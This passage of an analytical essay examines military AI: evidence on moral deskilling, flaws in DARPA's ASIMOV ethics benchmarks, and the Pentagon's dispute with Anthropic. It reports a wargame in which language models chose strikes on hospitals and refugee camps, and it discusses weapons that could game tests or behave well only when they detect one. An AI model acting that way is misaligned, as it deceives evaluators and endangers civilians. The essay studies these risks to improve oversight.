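Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, believes early examples are visible in Gaza. The first of the paper's two case studies covers American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drones attacked unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of terrorists. People piloted the drones remotely and several others usually watched the video, but some strikes still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Güneysu takes this mainly as a warning that weapons with no pilot would do worse.

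The second case is the Israeli army's use of software to pick targets in Gaza. Güneysu quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person listed by a system called Lavender, just to make sure that the target was male. One of Abraham's sources called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". Güneysu also cites soldiers who ridiculed dead and bereaved civilians, and infers that the troops' moral habits had begun to decay.

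These allegations are grave, but they are weak evidence of deskilling, which is a change over time. Güneysu does not compare anyone's judgement before and after they began using the software. He also offers other explanations, including harsh rules of engagement, a long-standing military culture and the great imbalance of power, and says more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds because the army allows it might judge well if given an hour. Soldiers who mock the dead may know that it is wrong, in which case the problem is a lack of decency rather than of skill. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the same targeting systems and expressly decline to say whether the officers who used them lost any moral ability.

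Guha and Galliott called Vallor's expectation of moral deskilling speculative. Güneysu replies that studies have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, so it would be natural for it to occur in armies too. Those studies are a reason to look for deskilling in armies, but they don't show that it occurs there.

#### Cadets who ignored the machine

People who ignore software are unlikely to lose a skill by relying on it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether trainee officers would ignore it. In 2024, 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached a friendly soldier, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated an AI's identification of objects on the screen,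 and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law.

The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong, but the object the stranger was carrying often did. In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when he had a camera than when he had a rifle, and their mistake with the camera was to shoot. The labels did not help, even though the cadets' unaided judgement clearly had room to improve.

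Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. In Holbrook's experiment, where people could not look at the marked image again, most deferred to the robot. Medics may therefore keep more of their judgement if they examine casualties themselves. But the cadets took part in only one session, which is too short for a skill to be lost through disuse.

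### What happened to doctors who used AI

The most cited evidence that professionals lose skill through AI is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

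Before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years. One possible explanation is that doctors who have got used to waiting for a marker search less when there isn't one. In another study, people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on.

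Because the study was observational, something else could have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou notes that it is unclear how the researchers selected them. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so that difference cannot explain the fall. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

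A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same thing. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and again without it. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
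|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was gone. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31%, adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced Norwegians, the plausible range ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. That phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

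Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once people stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that decides to give up its software, but it would be less reassuring for the medic, whose tablet may fail during an emergency, leaving no time to readjust.

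A Japanese study of the same kind of software also found that detection without AI did not decline, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because the study ran for three years, and doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. Sánchez (2026), in a review of AI and clinical reasoning titled *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the evidence for lost skill as only a "signal", the review's term for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

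Choosing between two patients with equal chances differs from spotting a growth, because the doctor must weigh reasons rather than rely on perception, and no laboratory can confirm the choice. Moral judgement might fade more slowly than the skill of spotting growths, since people also use it at home and with friends. Its decline might also go unnoticed, because there is no detection rate to track. Vallor, Güneysu, and Ringquist and Thompson report no measurements of moral judgement before and after people came to rely on such software, so the claim that this reliance weakens moral skill remains a prediction.

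### Could the software train medics instead?

Vallor suggests that AI could improve moral skill by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield, or by showing soldiers how their habits compare with the standards of their profession. ITM's methods seem well suited to the second task, because the researchers already measure how strongly a medic favours their own unit. An instructor could tell a medic, "In 14 of your last 20 close cases you sent our soldier. Why?" Many medics would be surprised by their results, and a medic who knows about a bias can at least try to resist it.

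Disagreement could also be useful in training, where the algorithm least like the medic might be better than the one most like them. If it gave the helicopter seat to the allied soldier, the medic would have to explain to a colleague why they had chosen the rifleman. In the field, however, an aligned algorithm is designed to minimize such disagreement.

A trainee who tried to maximise an alignment score would learn only to imitate, so instructors would need a different standard. Article 12 provides that standard when one patient's need is more urgent. Where reasonable people disagree, the useful feedback is criticism of the trainee's reasons, which an experienced medic can provide better than a score can.

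Second, Vallor doubts that simulations have enough detail or moral weight to produce real virtue. Nobody dies in an exercise, and a medic who chooses well in virtual reality may freeze when a friend is wounded. But triage training has to rely heavily on simulation, with or without AI, because nobody can schedule a real mass-casualty event. The fair comparison is therefore between exercises with and without good feedback.

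In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was marking them, but showed no significant lasting gain once it was switched off. This suggests that using the software is not enough to build lasting skill. Medics who watch an algorithm make good choices may also learn little from it. To learn, they would probably have to choose first, see where the algorithm differed, and then defend or change their answer. Ringquist and Thompson also want staff to train both with and without AI, which would at least reveal who could no longer manage without it.

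### How to test for moral deskilling in medics

A convincing study would follow medics for a year or more. Researchers would randomly assign whole units to use software that ranks casualties, software that shows only medical information, or no software. They would include both new recruits and experienced medics to distinguish failing to learn a skill from losing it. Everyone would take the same tests without software at the start, during the study and at the end. They would take them again a few months after software use ended, to show whether any loss was temporary.

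The tests would have to measure several abilities separately:

- **Medical assessment:** whether the medic can tell whose wound is more urgent. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a decline in medical skill for a moral one.
- **Noticing:** whether the medic sees, without a prompt, that a case raises a moral question, such as a wounded prisoner at the back of the queue.
- **Applying a known rule:** how often the medic breaks Article 12 when a friend and an enemy both need treatment.
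- **Judging a close case:** whether the medic's choice stays the same when researchers swap the patients' uniforms, and how well the medic explains it to assessors who do not know which group the medic is in.
- **Supervising:** how often the medic catches a planted ranking that is medically plausible but favours the wrong person for the wrong reason.
- **Acting:** whether the medic does what they judged right in a noisy, exhausting exercise, when a superior is pressing for something else.

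Researchers should not treat a change in a medic's ITM attributes as a loss of skill, because a medic who comes to care less about unit loyalty may have matured.

Such a study need not be very large. Suppose medics without software break Article 12 in 10% of test cases. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%, researchers would need about 680 decisions from each group. With 20 cases per medic, that means at least 35 medics in each group, and perhaps a hundred, because one medic's answers tend to resemble each other. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people for a trial of trust, so an army should be able to run a larger trial of judgement.

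## Do ethics benchmarks restrain military AI or only make it look ethical?

Through its ASIMOV program, DARPA wants to test the ethical conduct of autonomous weapons in simulation and score it numerically. Some critics doubt that a number can measure ethical conduct at all. Others think that even an accurate number could amount to ethics-washing, because it would make a weapon easier to accept without limiting its use. The benchmarks can find serious faults, and one DARPA-funded team has published one. But no rule obliges the Pentagon to act on a bad score, and in 2026 it refused to let a supplier limit how it uses AI.

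### How a simulated flight becomes an ethics score

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, give a detailed account of one such test. Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, developed it with university and industry partners, using DARPA funding. They tried it on a simulated drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar and reports what it finds. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers break the Pentagon's five AI principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 "observables" that a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.
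2. A user describes a mission in ordinary English, and a language model turns the description into a simulated scene.
3. Software produces thousands of versions of the scene, changing details such as the weather, the satellite navigation signal and the number of bystanders.
4. The drone flies the mission in each version while the simulator records what it does.
5. Each observable that the drone achieves earns a score roughly equal to its difficulty in that version, and the software combines these scores into ratings for the attributes and principles.

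In the paper's vehicle-recognition example, a table rates the time of day, rain, fog and altitude from 10 to 100, and the lowest of the four ratings becomes the scene's "ethical difficulty". A drone that succeeds in thick fog and very light rain therefore gets credit only for the light rain.

That is a cautious way to award credit, but a strange measure of ethics. Rain makes it harder to see a truck, not to judge whether attacking it would be right. In ASIMOV's founding call, DARPA said it wanted to understand how weapons reason about ethical choices, not how well they detect objects. The defence of this measure is that mistaken identity kills civilians, so a drone that confuses a bus with a missile launcher cannot act lawfully. In their own experiment, Diller and colleagues also varied the number of civilians and how close they were.

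The way the scores combine is a bigger problem. An attribute's score is the lowest difficulty among the checks that the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share of checks passed. The paper's worked example has three checks:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Check with difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Check with difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Check with difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
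| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

The drone did worse in the second run but scored higher, because the calculation excluded the easiest check once the drone failed it. Suppose this check is whether the drone refrains from marking a target beside bystanders. A drone that always failed it would score 50, while one that always passed would score 30. Diller and colleagues acknowledge the effect and report both figures, but a manufacturer might print only the score in a sales brochure.

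Confidence can also be misleading. If every check counted equally, a drone that failed only one of the 135 checks, because it always marked targets beside civilians, would have a confidence of 99%. Anyone relying on the benchmark needs to see the results for each attribute.

The results Diller and colleagues published for five attributes are the best argument for the method. The drone was good at telling bystanders from enemies and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy scenes. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. Better cameras would not have solved the problem, since the drone could already recognise the bystanders. The test had distinguished a failure of reasoning from a failure of perception, as DARPA had asked.

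### Is ethics quantitative?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". Asaro said that an AI can practise chess billions of times, but that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them.

This describes moral character well, but a benchmark can measure conduct alone. A weapon can avoid hospitals without having a conscience, just as a car can stop at a red light without one. It is less clear how much of ethical conduct testers can quantify.

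*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) counted the targets that three language models chose in 90 simulated crises, 30 per model. In each crisis, a single model played six rival nations over 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. Five of the options were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which the law of armed conflict protects. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which an army may sometimes attack lawfully.

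| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

If every nation used all its actions, each simulation contained 252 actions, and Llama chose a civilian target in about one of every 73. Llama and Gemini differed statistically significantly in the number of civilian strikes, but neither differed significantly from GPT-4o. The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. Drinkall assigned an average of 16.5 civilian deaths to each civilian or dual-use strike in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five.

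Newer models have since replaced all three, none of which was adapted for military use. Drinkall also points out that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human players for comparison. The study therefore cannot show whether officers would have done better. It does show that models can behave very differently in the same crisis, which an army would want to know before choosing one.

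Average deaths per strike is a reasonable measure, but it can mislead. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. A model that bombed only one hospital would average 210 deaths per strike. If it also bombed 19 bridges, its average would fall to about 15, even though it would have killed more people. Drinkall addresses this by also reporting the number of strikes and the worst strike in each simulation.

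Asaro's claim is too broad, because testers can usefully count violations of a clear rule, such as the ban on attacking a refugee camp. But the number of strikes on power stations does not show how many were unlawful. Each strike's legality depends on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage, and competent lawyers can disagree about what is excessive.

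### Whose standards does the score apply?

When a choice involves several values, someone has to decide how much each one counts. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a way for a weapon to weigh protecting its own side's forces against proportionality. The weapon could run simulations, set the weights itself and then decide whether to fire.

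Suppose firing scores 0.9 for protecting friendly forces and 0.3 for proportionality, while holding fire scores 0.2 and 0.9. If force protection gets 70% of the weight, firing wins 0.72 to 0.41. If proportionality gets 70%, holding fire wins 0.69 to 0.48, even though the facts are the same. If software derives the weights, someone still has to make a moral choice when choosing the formula it uses.

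The same problem affects REBAR, whose users can adjust the tables that define difficulty. They may have good reason to, since a unit in a desert and one at sea face different conditions. But a user who raised the rating for light rain from 20 to 40 could double a drone's score in some scenes without improving the drone, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same table.

DARPA gives the armed forces a say in what its ethics benchmarks cover. According to the founding call, the "user community" sets the number of conditions a benchmark should cover, which DARPA expects to be more than 100. A government team that includes the armed services judges whether the coverage is acceptable. Neither group includes the people a weapon might harm. An outside ethics group is supposed to bring in views beyond military values, but its role is advisory.

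Some of the five principles describe people rather than machines. "Responsible" requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and "traceable" requires them to understand the technology. Testing a simulated drone cannot show whether they do either. "Governable" requires the ability to switch a system off, but Diller and colleagues say that simulation cannot measure how reliable a physical kill switch is, so a weapon could score highly on this principle even if its off switch does not work.

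#### The pull of the commander's intent

ASIMOV treats following the commander's intent as a key part of ethical performance. One argument for this is that a weapon that ignores its commander's limits is dangerous, and those limits often protect civilians. The founding call also says that recent DARPA programmes performed better when they explicitly included military values.

Obedience and ethics can conflict, and a combined score may hide the conflict. REBAR's ethics rating includes a score for accomplishing the mission, and the simulated drone did well on it while marking targets beside civilians. If a commander ordered an unlawful strike, a weapon that did not carry it out would lose marks for failing its mission. Testers could avoid this by scoring obedience and lawfulness separately, and by not counting a refusal of an unlawful order as a failure.

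### Passing the test without being safe

DARPA says that ASIMOV's work will be public and that it intends to make the resulting tools available to everyone. This would let critics examine the tests, but it would also let developers train their systems to pass them. A company could train its drone in the simulated towns until it reliably avoided simulated pedestrians, but this would not guarantee that it avoided real ones. New scenes would help, but a drone could still learn patterns specific to the software that generates them.

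A weapon might also behave well only when it detects a test. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a system that learns could develop similar behaviour on its own if simulated scenes looked different from real ones and only the simulated ones affected its score.

DARPA has planned some protection against this. It requires contractors to use algorithms whose inner workings testers can examine, and its second phase allows for comparing simulated scenes with real sensor data. But it expects future weapons to be less open to inspection. Assessors could publish their method, keep the final scenes secret and include some unannounced tests with real equipment.

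It is even easier to train models to pass tests of legal knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions, drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, to 21 language models and found systematic failures. Those failures are a good reason for caution, but a high score would be weaker evidence of safety, because a model could learn every answer and still choose the refugee camp from Drinkall's list of options.

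Besides coverage and repeatability, ASIMOV has a third target, which DARPA calls compactness, to keep benchmarks simple enough to use. If a benchmark needs 100 inputs and a shortened version does nearly as well with 40, the compactness is 100/40, or 2.5. The shortened version has to keep only 90% of the coverage that the original achieved in the first phase. The definition does not specify which situations contractors may drop, and rare ones, such as soldiers surrendering beside a working gun, may be among the most important.

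### Could the research show that ethics cannot be measured?

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and former visiting scholar at DARPA, offers a modest defence of the programme. She told The New Republic that DARPA does not necessarily believe a computer can capture ethics, and that it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can.

This is a good reason to pay for the research as long as it can produce a negative answer. Measuring coverage and repeatability cannot produce one, because both measures assume the correct scores are already known. A better test would be to have lawyers, officers and civilians from war zones rank a hundred scenes by ethical difficulty without seeing the benchmark's ratings. If they largely agreed with each other but not with the benchmark, the benchmark would have failed. If they disagreed among themselves, no single rating could represent their views,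 and DARPA would have learned of an important limit to the idea.

### Weapons makers and the ethics of weapons

ASIMOV's seven contractors include the weapons makers RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that Raytheon's involvement was "kind of an Onion headline", referring to the satirical newspaper, because the company was going to make the weapons whose ethics it was working out. RTX's BBN unit also works on ITM, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Selects Performers For Trustworthy 'In The Moment' Algorithms*.

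The philosopher had lost the competition and may have been bitter about it, but the conflict of interest is real. In the first phase, contractors choose many of their own test scenes. A weapons company might innocently choose problems that its products already handle well, because those are the problems its engineers understand best.

ASIMOV has some safeguards. Not every contractor is a weapons company; the University of New South Wales holds one of the contracts, and its partners at Arizona State University announced the work as research in military ethics. A government team from DARPA, military testers and the armed services evaluates the benchmarks and can add its own scenes. Weapons makers also know how weapons fail, which an ethicist may not. Asaro was less troubled than the philosopher and said that contractors decide the ethical terms for their own weapons "anyway". ASIMOV at least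 requires them to write down some of those decisions.

The conflict of interest would become serious if Lockheed Martin offered the Pentagon a weapon that scored well on a benchmark Lockheed Martin had helped write. The Pentagon could prevent this by ruling that no product may be scored on a benchmark its maker helped write.

### Suchman and Schwarz on "responsible" AI

The charge of ethics-washing is older than ASIMOV. When the Pentagon adopted its five principles in 2020, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman told the Associated Press that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", as the technology site Input reported. She cited the word "appropriate", as in appropriate levels of judgement, which she said could mean almost anything. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, replied that the vagueness would keep the military from being stuck with outdated rules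 in a fast-changing field. He also argued that the principles gave the United States the moral high ground over Russia and China.

ASIMOV addresses Suchman's criticism in one respect, because a benchmark has to replace "appropriate" with something definite. In REBAR's example, recognising a vehicle means detecting it in at least half of the camera frames, with the software's confidence above 0.35. Critics can now argue about whether half is enough. But because the threshold is so precise, it is easy to mistake it for a standard of care towards people, when it only defines whether the software has recognised a vehicle.

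In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that military debates have reduced "responsibility", a word that comes from the idea of answering to another person, to a list of legal and technical requirements for a system to meet. Since not everything lawful is ethical, the loose phrase "responsible AI" risks stripping ethical thinking about war of its substance. Schwarz would rather ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz wrote that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from militaries built around AI.

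Filler likewise distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement, and calls it dangerous to treat ethics in war as technical compliance. Filler argues that leaders often face decisions in which every option does some harm, and that they remain morally answerable for that harm.

Schwarz is right that a benchmark can show how well a weapon meets a requirement but cannot show whether anyone should build the weapon. A perfect score for discriminate fire would not justify an unjust war. The measurement still matters to people living near a target, who have a strong interest in whether a drone holds its fire when they are close by, whatever they think of the war. The objection is strongest when officials present a score as settling whether the weapon should be built.

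### What the funding calls reveal

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the Pentagon's research funding calls to identify its aims. They downloaded 46,175 US government funding calls, narrowed them to the 9,292 Pentagon calls and kept 7,187 documents issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group the documents, then closely read three long-running series and a selection of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield.

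They found a recurring pattern, which they named "one small problem", in which a call praises a technology, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. For example, a 2021 call praised the "dramatic success" of a form of machine learning at games such as chess and Go, but said its use on practical problems was uncertain. Calls in 2017 and 2018 dismissed deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, for its "crippling fragility". After about 2020, calls treated its military use as inevitable while still listing its flaws.

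Widder and colleagues also argue that the label "basic research" gives academics moral cover. One programme invites "blue sky" research with no product in mind, then asks for work related to national security and new military capabilities. Researchers can tell themselves they are only doing science, while the funding directs their work towards military uses.

The study period ended just before DARPA issued the ASIMOV call, but the call fits the pattern. It describes autonomy as immensely valuable to the military and presents the lack of an objective ethical test as a problem for research to solve. It also says that quantitative standards would be "critical to wider acceptance of autonomy". The benchmark is therefore meant to help autonomous systems spread as well as to measure them.

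This evidence is limited because the study interprets selected documents and does not count how often the pattern occurs. Funding calls also show what an agency hopes for, not what researchers do with the money. Almost any research proposal, including one for a cancer drug, follows the same pattern of praising an idea and then explaining what is still wrong with it.

A standard that helps a technology spread is not ethics-washing if it also makes the technology safer. DARPA compares its readiness levels to the National Electrical Code, the American rules for safe wiring. The code made electricity more acceptable and prevented fires, because inspectors can refuse to approve a badly wired house. But DARPA says that ASIMOV is "not attempting to create a formal standard", so the programme gives no inspector that power. Future programmes could create such a standard from its results.

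### Advisers, publication and public promises

Defenders can point to three features of DARPA's ASIMOV program that a publicity exercise would not need. One is an outside ethics group, which helps define test conditions, comments on how contractors break military values into parts, and reviews how the tested systems behave. The group can improve the work, but DARPA promises only to review its input.

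The presence of advisers can mislead. When the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, issued AI guidelines in 2021, it named Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of military AI, as a consultant. Input's *The military assures us a lot of thought goes into building killer robots* quotes a spokesperson for the AI Now Institute, where Whittaker was faculty director. The spokesperson said that Whittaker had met officials once, to raise concerns, and that calling this a consultation "could be read as a form of ethics-washing". ASIMOV's group could avoid the same suspicion by publishing its advice and DARPA's responses.

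A stronger reply is that DARPA cleared the REBAR paper for unlimited public release even though the paper reported that a drone was unfit for use near civilians. But ASIMOV is also subject to a guide on controlled information, which is unclassified material that the government restricts. The drone was also a demonstration that no manufacturer was trying to sell. Nobody yet knows whether the Pentagon would publish an equally bad result for a weapon it had spent billions on.

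Finally, a public promise gives people something to hold the government to. If the Pentagon says its AI will be governable, a member of Congress can ask why a particular drone has no reliable off switch. This works even if officials made the promise for show, but only if the promise keeps its meaning and someone has the power to enforce it.

### What the Pentagon did in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025, while the first phase of ASIMOV's work on ethics benchmarks was still under way. According to Drinkall, the contracts covered uses including planning, targeting and help with decisions. ASIMOV concentrates on autonomous weapons, so its results would not have applied directly to all of this work.

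In January 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reports that its section on "responsible AI" is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage Defense One quotes attacks diversity programmes and "ideological 'tuning'" of models but does not repeal the five principles. However, the strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which prevents suppliers from adding their own ethical limits.

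That requirement led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. It refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

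The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside in August, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one in a separate case under a procurement security law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. That ruling still stood in late November, although *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case.

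The government has a serious argument. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army cannot plan properly if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Even people who want strict limits on autonomous weapons might prefer legislators to set them.

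The dispute therefore does not prove that the Pentagon's own ethics work is a sham. Refusing a supplier's limits is different from ignoring an internal test, and DARPA cleared REBAR for release after the January strategy. But the Pentagon's conduct does weaken the argument that public promises restrain it. Suchman complained in 2020 that officials could interpret the principles as they liked, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes Hegseth giving "responsible AI" a meaning specific to the department. Critics can still quote a promise that officials are free to redefine, but it does little to restrain those officials.

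The dispute may also affect people who test weapons. A contractor that has seen the government cut off a supplier over a disagreement about limits might hesitate to publish a damaging score. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a good reason not to let contractors decide whether to publish.

### How to tell restraint from display

Independent assessors are the most obvious sign that a benchmark restrains military AI. ASIMOV's government team is independent of the contractors, but it includes the armed services that would use the weapons. A stronger arrangement would assign the final tests to a body that neither sells nor uses weapons, perhaps one that reports to Congress. That body would need access to the software's internal reasoning, test scenes the developer had never seen, and funding that did not depend on its findings.

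Assessors should also publish failures. They might have to keep some test scenes secret, because an enemy could exploit the details of some weaknesses, but they could still publish how many systems they tested, how many failed and on which principles. If every weapon passed year after year, outsiders would need the failures from early prototypes to tell whether the weapons were excellent or the test was too easy.

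Most important, a bad score must be able to stop a deployment. This requires someone to set the pass mark before testing begins, so that nobody can lower it to suit a favoured weapon. Suppose a drone passes only if it marks a target beside civilians in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated flights. If it completes about 3,000 independent flights without doing so once, testers can be 95% confident that it meets the rule in scenes of that kind. REBAR can generate enough flights, so the cost of testing would not justify going without such a rule.

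Commanders may sometimes want an exception, for example when the alternative is an older weapon that would kill more civilians. A named senior officer could then sign a waiver stating the score, the reason and an expiry date, and send a copy to the assessors. If the drone later killed civilians, investigators would know who had seen the warning and approved the drone's use anyway.
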